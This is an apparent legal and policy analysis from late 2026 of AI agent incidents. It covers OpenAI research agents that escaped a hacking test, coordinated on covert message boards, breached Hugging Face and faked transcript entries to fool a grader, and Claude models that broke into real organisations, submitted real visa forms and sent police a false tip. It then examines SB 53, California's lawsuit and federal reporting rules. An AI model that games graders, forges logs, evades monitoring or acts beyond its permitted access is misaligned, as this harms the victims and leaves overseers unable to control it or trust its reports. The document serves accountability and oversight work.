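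Many of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Instead of giving up, agents exploited an internal software package service to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board, of which about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 per cent were copies of a single unreleased research model.

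The agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat. They had already worked out how to generate the hidden strings, but they had read the paper describing the test and assumed, in their written reasoning, that a grader would check whether they had used the intended flaw. They searched Hugging Face for clues about the grader. Over the weekend of 11 and 12 July, they spread through several of the company's internal systems and obtained some private data, using previously unknown software flaws and credentials that other people had left exposed online. The attack was unnecessary even for cheating, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check which flaw an agent had used.

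Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days, with the help of AI software that sorts its security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack. The company had reconstructed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible.

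OpenAI's agents were still active at that point. Between 13 and 19 July they broke further into OpenAI's own network and gained administrator control of a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI's staff to them. The staff linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI announced its involvement the next day. California's attorney general says OpenAI gave a different account, in which Hugging Face alerted the company. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with the discovery.

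### Warnings in May and early July

OpenAI had earlier chances to discover the problem. During a training run on 12 May, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. On 26 May, another agent reached the internet without permission. A team at OpenAI saw both kinds of behaviour in late May, but the training continued.

By 4 July the agents were using the package service so heavily that it crashed. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed one of the holes the agents had used, and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. Then the hacking tests resumed. OpenAI says the leaders handling the response did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. Agents had set up a new board by 8 July.

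OpenAI already had software that scans models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The May events are a good argument for reporting near-misses. If California had required a report of uninstructed internet access within 15 days of discovery, OpenAI would have had to file one by mid-June, almost a month before the attack. Even if the state had done nothing with it, somebody at OpenAI would have had to write down what the agents were doing, and the people who dealt with the July crash might then have known what had caused it.

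A day before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed that a different unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. In late July OpenAI added that its agents had entered four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more during other tests. In early September Reuters connected OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, according to Mission Local. That month OpenAI also released six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, which CBS News covered in *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

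### Why SB 53 did not require a report

The California emergency official who told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" was mostly right. Two of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident, those involving stolen model weights and loss of control, require a death or physical injury. Nobody died or was injured in the attack, so neither applies, even though OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents.

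*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* attributes the injury requirement to the bill's final amendments. The California Legislature's bill analysis also lists it among the changes, saying that some categories were narrowed to incidents that actually cause harm. Without that change, OpenAI would probably have had to report the escape, assuming the company had used enough computing power on the research model for it to count as a frontier model.

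The category for catastrophic risks comes closer to fitting. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision and evaded their developer's control, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers both. But neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face has published anything that suggests losses near the definition's thresholds, so the attack would count only under the broad reading of "harm".

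That leaves deception. In the list drawn up by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, this is the only category with an exclusion for evaluations, and it covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Press coverage described the exclusion as much broader. KQED reported that SB 53 "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running", and Mission Local also described the reporting duty as limited to incidents outside an evaluation. But if an agent had injured someone during ExploitGym, OpenAI would have had to report it. Even in the deception category, the exclusion probably would not have helped OpenAI, because ExploitGym tests hacking.

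On 26 August, 16 days after the hearing, Wijk and colleagues reported that about 7 per cent of the agent transcripts they examined contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the fakes they found were small and obvious experiments. In the reasoning they read, the agents planned to use the technique on the test's automated grader, not on OpenAI's staff. OpenAI could argue that the agents had not used deception against their developer. The state could answer that a developer relies on those transcripts to monitor its agents, so faking them undermines its monitoring whatever the purpose.

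California would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, which would make it harder for the company to deny that risk. But the fakes were a minor part of the attack, and the agents did not need them to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI probably had no duty to report, but its case is weaker on deception than on the other three categories.

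### How California's politicians responded

Scott Wiener, SB 53's author, told KQED in late July that he still considered the law strong but did not think the work was finished. In September he told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack.

Governor Gavin Newsom's office replied that he had signed SB 53 and that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That is true only in a limited sense, since any change to the definitions would require new legislation. The emergency office said SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. In this incident, however, the attackers were OpenAI's own models.

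Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." The reporting trigger is so narrow that an absence of reports could mean either that every developer obeyed the law and had nothing to report, or that one had hidden a fatal incident.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began searching its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests had left the connection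 open.

In the first incident, a model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran, including one that belonged to a security firm. The third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

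Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed the attack. They might never have found out if OpenAI had not disclosed its incident publicly. A confidential report from OpenAI to California's emergency office would have given Anthropic no reason to start looking.

In August, while collecting transcripts for outside investigators, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, dating from January, that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

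The UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, revealed the next case on 4 August. It reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of a hacking test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its normal practice at the time. Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on 23 October.

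Reports about Meta's and Google's models came later. In late July, KQED pointed out that the two companies' silence did not prove that their models had never escaped. In September, Mission Local listed Meta among the companies whose models had entered outside organisations' systems, and The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies during tests.

### The visa forms and the murder tip

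Two of Anthropic's later disclosures involved no hacking. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found and submitted the real form on a live State Department site, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. It did this 20 times. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one application to May and 19 to August, and says that none had been processed when the problem was discovered. If Anthropic had caught the first application in May, it could have prevented the other 19.

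The other case began on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a false one, posing as someone who might know something about a case. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them. Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. Hoefer says Anthropic detected it in late September and notified police in early October.

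| Incident in 2026 | Happened | Developer detected it | Developer told the victim | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | From 10 July | 19 July | By 21 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Three Claude models break into three organisations | April onwards | 24 July | 27 July, though one was hard to reach | 30 July |
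| Claude submits visa applications | May and August | By 9 October | By 9 October | 9 October |
| Claude sends police a false tip | 18 July | Late September | Early October | 9 October |

The companies usually disclosed incidents quickly once they had detected them. OpenAI went public two days after its security alert, and Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents six days after finding them. Detection took much longer: about nine days for the Hugging Face attack, more than two months for the police tip, about three months for the earliest of the April incidents, and about seven months for the January break-in.

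A deadline of 15 days from discovery would therefore have changed little. The possible exceptions are the January break-in, which Anthropic found sometime in August and published on 9 September, and the visa applications, whose detection date is unclear. OpenAI's disclosure also looks much less prompt if its discovery dates from late May, when its staff first saw agents reaching the internet.

### What the companies told the public

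The voluntary accounts eventually contained far more than SB 53 requires in a report, but OpenAI's took longer to appear. In late July, Fortune (2026) compared a 23-page report from Hugging Face with the seven bullet points OpenAI released alongside it. OpenAI published its full 37-page report on 26 August, and the outside investigators' report was 91 pages long, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI's July statements also omitted the message boards, the warnings in May and the crash in early July, and described the test environment as "highly isolated". OpenAI said the agents had been after the test's solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. In a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, OpenAI revealed that agents had been using message boards since May. It then gave a fuller account in its August report.

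Anthropic had to correct itself too. In July it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. It said the models had believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew this explanation in September, after its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 episode with clearer evidence that the internet was real and found that the model's behaviour did not change much until that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic instead blamed recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing. It also disclosed that the model that attacked the similarly named company had deleted records, which the July account had not mentioned.

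Anthropic said its July analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly. That is a reasonable excuse, and a reason to let companies correct early reports without penalty. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's first versions were both more flattering than their later ones.

Readers of either company's reports could check little for themselves. Anthropic released one transcript, of the malicious software package, and withheld the others to protect the organisations affected. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covered the October cases, did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request, and gave less detail than it otherwise would have. Anthropic notified each government agency and briefed the White House. The Philadelphia police identified themselves the same day.

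### The limits on OpenAI's outside investigators

OpenAI invited three outsiders to study the Hugging Face attack. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI, though they had planned for two. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but OpenAI let them use its models for free in the analysis. They estimate that this use would have cost about $400,000.

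The investigators had good access for studying the agents, but the terms prevented them from assessing the company. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the May warnings and most of the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. Nearly all the evidence the investigators reviewed dated from 7 July or later, after the package service crashed. They agreed to answer seven questions about the models, their instructions and behaviour, and the test. They also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, or how well the company had investigated and responded.

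OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except the general terms of the arrangement, and it cut some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators said they had noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They could not run the main model themselves. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to get through the transcripts, although copies of it had taken part in the attack, and they warned that they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

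These terms fell short of what METR wants for serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, and that it had documented 44 cases of AI agents acting against users' intentions, escaping tests or faking results. Anthropic's September agreement with METR is broader than OpenAI's. It lasts at least eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information.

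Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the investigators had done a good job but had hardly discussed OpenAI's failures as an organisation. The investigators' agreement had excluded most of that subject. The public has had to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of what its staff knew in late May and why the tests resumed after the July crash.

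## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wanted to know whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how well the company had responded to the attack, two questions that its outside investigators had agreed not to examine. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, his office opened an investigation in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena on the 30th. Bonta sued OpenAI 47 days later, on 16 November.

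In *People v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco Superior Court, California is suing the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls. The state claims that they broke its Unfair Competition Law, a general consumer-protection statute, and that their testing is a public nuisance. No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

### What the state alleges

The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models unsafely, misleading the public about its safeguards, and withholding information from investigators.

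The state alleges that OpenAI knew its experimental models could be destructive and deceptive. It also alleges that OpenAI removed the protections it puts on released models, tested the experimental models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. In its complaint, the state calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". Hugging Face's security team allegedly needed two weeks of full-time work to repair the damage (Arntz, 2026, *OpenAI lost control of AI agents over 80 times, California alleges*).

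OpenAI itself had published some of the most useful evidence for California's case. Its August report revealed the warnings in May. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents the company used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in sandboxes strong enough to contain them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities, called for continuous monitoring. According to Arntz, the state says OpenAI did not monitor the models' reasoning live in the relevant training and test environments. OpenAI had already conceded in its August report that it did not do so during the hacking tests.

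The state accuses OpenAI of withholding information. It says the company answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

### Which allegations support which claim

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with the health, comfort or property of a whole community, such as a factory polluting a neighbourhood's air. California argues that unsafe tests threaten anyone with a computer connected to the internet. Only the testing allegations support the nuisance claim, because a misleading blog post does not create that threat.

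California courts have sometimes interpreted nuisance broadly. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies liable for lead paint in old houses because they had promoted it decades earlier while knowing it was dangerous. But in 2021 a judge in Orange County rejected a nuisance claim against four opioid makers, finding no proof that their marketing had caused improper prescriptions. Causation should be easier to prove against OpenAI, whose agents left detailed logs. The state may have more trouble showing that the danger affects a whole community and still exists. OpenAI can argue that its agents broke into a limited number of systems and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

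The Unfair Competition Law bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and a practice needs to meet only one of the three descriptions to violate the law. The testing allegations could succeed alone as an unfair practice if the court decides that the tests' harm outweighs their benefits or that the tests offend an established public policy. California courts disagree about which of these standards applies. The allegations of misleading assurances could succeed as a fraudulent practice even if the court found nothing wrong with the tests.

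The allegations about withheld information probably could not win the case by themselves, because withholding information from an investigator does not deceive customers. The state can instead ask a judge to order a company to comply with an investigative subpoena and to punish a refusal as contempt. The lawsuit may still get the state its information, because each side in a civil case can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath.

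### More than 80 losses of control and 27 disclosures

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that Bonta's press release gives the figure as "at least 80". Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted by Wells (2026) in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*.

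*California's OpenAI Lawsuit* (2026), The Stochastic Parrot's automated comparison of news coverage, reports that the news outlet NOTUS compared this figure with 27 public disclosures by OpenAI. Another count puts the disclosures at 28. One more disclosure, or one report counted as two, would account for the difference. OpenAI was also still adding to the total that autumn, publishing six reports in September and four more in October.

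The figure of 80 counts losses of control during testing, while the figure of 27 counts public reports of misaligned behaviour, so the difference between them is not the number of incidents OpenAI hid. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, which could include a model that deceives someone without leaving its sandbox. One report may also describe several incidents, or an incident outside testing.

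Late detection may explain part of the gap too. OpenAI rated two of the incidents it disclosed in October "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Counting the known incidents that OpenAI kept from the public would require comparing its internal list with its published reports, and the state says OpenAI has refused to provide the details.

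### Why the state did not use SB 53

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI probably had no duty under SB 53 to report the attack. Even a strong case about dangerous testing could have been held up by a dispute over whether the agents' faked transcripts counted as deception against the company.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements is narrower than the Unfair Competition Law, which lets the state challenge a promise about ordinary cybersecurity without linking it to catastrophic risk or a published framework. The Unfair Competition Law also lets the state ask a court to change how OpenAI tests its models, whereas SB 53's penalty provision allows only fines.

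The state could still rely on SB 53 indirectly, because the ban on "unlawful" practices covers breaches of other statutes. Bonta had also secured concessions from OpenAI when it restructured in October 2025, before SB 53 took effect, including a commitment to prioritise safety, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

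If California wins its case under general consumer law, the court could order OpenAI to report future escapes, but the order would not bind Anthropic, Google or Meta. Only the legislature can require all four companies to report.

### How a safety promise becomes a deception claim

Under the Unfair Competition Law, a statement is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the people it is aimed at. When the attorney general sues, he does not have to prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false, that anybody believed it, or that anybody lost money, which makes his case far easier to prove than a criminal false statement.

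The Federal Trade Commission Act has a similar rule. The FTC has to show that a company's statement, act or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and was material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. Here too, the agency does not have to prove intent.

The FTC's case against Uber is a close precedent. Uber had said it closely monitored employees' access to personal data. It built an automated system to do this but stopped using it within a year. The FTC accused Uber of deception in 2017, and Uber settled without paying a fine, since the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception. States often can, and in 2018 Uber paid them $148 million over the hack that Joe Sullivan had helped to hide.

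Silence is much safer under both laws. In California, an omission is usually fraudulent only if it contradicts something the company said or concerns a fact the company had a duty to disclose. The FTC took a similar view in 1984 in a case about International Harvester, whose tractors could spray hot fuel at the driver when the fuel cap came loose. The FTC decided that the company's failure to warn its customers adequately was not deceptive, although it was unfair.

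Suppose two AI developers run equally dangerous tests on the same kind of model without live monitoring. If only one has published a promise to monitor its models continuously, only that developer faces a deception claim. The state could accuse both of unfair practices, but it would then have to prove what adequate testing is, and there is little agreement about that.

SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks, which makes it harder for them to say nothing, but they can still write the frameworks vaguely. A court would probably dismiss "we take safety seriously" as too general to be true or false, but it can compare a promise of continuous monitoring with the company's logs.

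The Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI broke its own framework depends on the framework's wording. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "high" hacking ability, and the watchdog said this triggered a requirement for safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. The allegation remains unproven. The promise of continuous monitoring in the California case seems easier to enforce, but OpenAI may dispute which models and tests the promise covered.

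OpenAI may also argue that its posts about research are not advertising. Nike made a similar argument about press releases and letters defending conditions in its suppliers' factories. In 2002 the California Supreme Court held that these were commercial speech, which consumer law can regulate, because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to potential customers. Nike settled before trial. The ruling should help Bonta with posts that reassure OpenAI's customers, but less with a technical paper for other researchers. Ordinary ChatGPT users may not care how OpenAI tests models they cannot use, though businesses that trust OpenAI with their data have more reason to care.

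### Penalties and orders sought

California wants an injunction requiring safer testing, abatement of the alleged nuisance, and disgorgement of profits from the practices at issue. It also wants a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to Headwaters Wire. The profits would be hard to calculate because a hacking test earns nothing directly.

The alleged deception could cost OpenAI far more in penalties than the losses of control, because courts can count misleading statements by how many people they reached. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, or about 240,000 violations at $1,250 each. If the court counted violations this way and found that OpenAI's assurances had misled 100,000 Californians, the maximum penalty would be $500 million. If each of 80 losses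 of control counted once against each of the two defendants, the maximum would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. Anthropic's break-ins support his point that the problem is widespread, which might help OpenAI argue that its testing was no worse than normal. But that argument doesn't address the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI promised.

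The improvements may help OpenAI persuade a judge that no injunction is necessary. The state can point out that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and, according to the complaint, resumed it on 1 October, the day after Bonta served his subpoena.

### Other states, the FTC and the nonprofits

Most other state lawsuits against OpenAI concern its chatbot. Boone counted at least eight states that sued before California, alleging that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia. Florida sued in June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. These cases focus more on how a released product affects its users than on what happens in a company's tests.

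Some states have sought information or changes without suing. Alabama issued a subpoena, and in December 2025 dozens of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies about chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions. They asked the companies to notify users exposed to harmful answers. A letter like this has no legal force, but if a company replies with a specific promise and breaks it, a state may be able to sue for deception. Duball also notes reports that the FTC is investigating OpenAI and other developers.

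Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed their own case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* seeks only an injunction because private plaintiffs cannot collect civil penalties under that law. It lists incidents at several companies, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and one in which a model got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data.

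The nonprofits rely more on the companies' warnings than on their reassurances. They quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and cite Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Such warnings help prove that the companies knew about the danger, though they also make it harder to accuse them of hiding it. Bonta uses OpenAI's warnings the same way, noting that the company has talked about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

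To sue, the nonprofits, as private plaintiffs, must first show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice, a requirement that does not apply to the attorney general. In 2023 the California Supreme Court allowed an organisation to meet this requirement by showing that it had diverted staff time to fight the practice, as long as it did not do so merely to bring the lawsuit. The nonprofits would still have to connect that expense to each of the five companies, some of which have had far fewer known incidents than OpenAI.

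## Reporting to the US government without a statute

If California wins its case, the order will bind only OpenAI. The Trump administration has asked all the leading developers to report incidents. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, wrote on 30 November that no federal law clearly requires companies to report when their models break out, so the requests depend on the companies' goodwill and on powers the government holds for other purposes.

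### The task force's demand

In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted visa applications, the White House's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. The task force's leaders warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

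Complaints about delay were reasonable. Fischer and Presta report that after OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

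But the word "must" overstates the task force's power. A federal agency can impose a binding duty only if Congress has authorised it to, and it usually has to publish a proposed rule and take comments first. NHTSA issued its crash-reporting order under that kind of power. The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October, and Stan, citing a White House account, says its members did not discuss any new laws or rules.

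The warning still carries some weight because the officials behind it have other jobs. Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's vice chairs, also chairs the FTC. He could not fine a developer for reporting an incident to the White House late, but his agency could sue a developer that misled its customers about one.

The task force put Emil Michael, a defence under secretary, in charge of building a reporting system. The system is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), so it would cover attacks on models as well as misbehaviour by them. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on AI risks, including "model control and accountability", according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The task force has 120 days from its first meeting, until 12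 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI.

By mid-November the task force had apparently softened its approach. It advised federal agencies to limit for 12 months the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software company's website. Michael was still working out the reporting process with the companies.

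Advice to federal agencies does not bind states or private plaintiffs. California's attorney general sued OpenAI that same month, relying partly on facts that OpenAI itself had published.

### The White House Accord

The companies' own promises are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI chief executives signed in September 2026. Semafor, in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), called the accord "nonbinding", which describes its legal force better than President Trump's term, "morally binding".

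The accord originally had no deadlines. In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to some, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

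None of these commitments is a promise to report incidents to the government. An auditor might find an incident that the company had missed or kept quiet, but the auditors don't have to finish by any set date. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

The accord could still matter in court. If a company falsely announced that it had hired an independent auditor, the FTC or a state could treat the announcement as deceptive, as California has done with OpenAI's assurances about monitoring. A company that admitted missing the deadline would face much less legal risk.

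### What the federal guidance counts as an incident

On 16 October, the day after the task force's meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and testing. The guidance is the most precise federal account of what developers should look for.

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as a "significant" uninstructed action that compromises the operator's controls. Those controls include implicit policies, so an action can count as a control incident even if the developer never thought to forbid it.

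The visa applications fit this definition well, because the limits of a practice exercise were obvious even if nobody had written them down. The false murder tip is a harder case because Anthropic had asked Claude to invent tasks and carry them out, so the company could argue that the model was following instructions. Calling the tip a control incident depends on an implicit rule against lying to the police.

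Under the federal definition that the guidance quotes, a cybersecurity incident is an event that threatens, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system, or that breaks security rules. One event can be both kinds of incident. OpenAI's agents, for example, caused a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face. But an agent could also cause a control incident without compromising any computer system, such as by moving machinery, making a payment or contacting a stranger without permission.

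The guidance excludes actions that an attacker caused, including through a backdoor planted in the model, so a developer may have to investigate an incident before it knows whether the guidance covers it. The government should still learn of these attacks, since Michael's system is meant to cover them.

A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. By these definitions, OpenAI had at least a near-miss, and probably a full control incident, on 26 May, when an agent reached the internet without permission. OpenAI could have argued that a single connection was not "significant". The agencies tell each developer to set its own criteria for how serious an action has to be and leave a common severity score to future work, so two companies could classify the same event differently.

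### What to record and whom to tell

Several of the practices address failures that OpenAI had already suffered. One is to limit communication between agents to intended channels, which would have ruled out the message boards. Another is to send any necessary internet traffic through a monitored gateway. A third is for developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in their environment.

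According to Hoefer, developers should respond to an incident by preserving the evidence, reconstructing what the agents did, finding the root cause and writing an after-action report. They should also keep logs that are hard to tamper with, because some of OpenAI's agents faked entries in their transcripts. Developers should strengthen containment before restarting the agents. OpenAI had only partly done this when it resumed its tests in July.

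The guidance has separate practices for contacting affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public. Hoefer says developers can share information about incidents and near-misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA. None of the three regulates AI developers, which may make developers more frank, but voluntary guidance cannot give companies the legal protection that comes with reporting aviation incidents to NASA. Developers should also set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents to them. Hugging Face could not have used one at first, because it did not know whose agents had attacked it.

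The guidance will probably change. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists remaining work, including an update of the agency's main guidelines on responding to cyber incidents and a clearer division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users.

A mandatory federal reporting system for cyber incidents is also coming, but it will mainly require reports from victims. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring critical-infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents to CISA. The rule that would put the law into effect was still awaiting White House review on 10 November 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital might have to report it, but the agent's developer would not have to unless the rule covered the developer and its own systems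 were also hit.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 25 June 2026, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require developers to report incidents and would give the Commerce Department 180 days to decide which models and developers could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Unlike the state laws, it sets no computing threshold, so the department could cover a capable model that took relatively little computing to train.

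The bill would require developers to report a model's attempts to deceive its operators, evade oversight, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems. They would also have to report thefts of model weights and some attempted thefts, and all of these incidents would be reportable even if no one was injured. The bill exempts behaviour that arises solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it, but only if the model is not in production and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act once deployed.

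The bill also covers dangerous capabilities, even if nothing has gone wrong. A developer would have to report any model that could seriously help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, or that had shown, unprompted, that it could greatly speed up AI research in ways with serious implications for security. Frontier developers might have to file such a report for almost every major model, which could make reports of actual incidents easier to miss.

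A near-miss counts only if the incident would have posed a serious risk and was avoided for reasons unrelated to the developer's safeguards, such as luck. This spares companies from reporting every attack that their defences stop. But if three of a company's four safeguards failed and the last one worked, the company might not have to report the near-miss, although regulators could learn a lot from it. The federal guidance does not exclude near-misses that safeguards stopped.

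Under the bill, the developer would have to report within seven days of when it "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has happened, and sooner if there is an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. It would have to give the date of discovery and any known cause or safeguard failure, neither of which SB 53 requires. If the bill had been in force and had covered OpenAI's research model, the company would probably have had to report the unauthorised internet access by about 7 June, a month before the attack. The evaluation exemption would not have applied if the agent was in training at the time, as it appears to have been.

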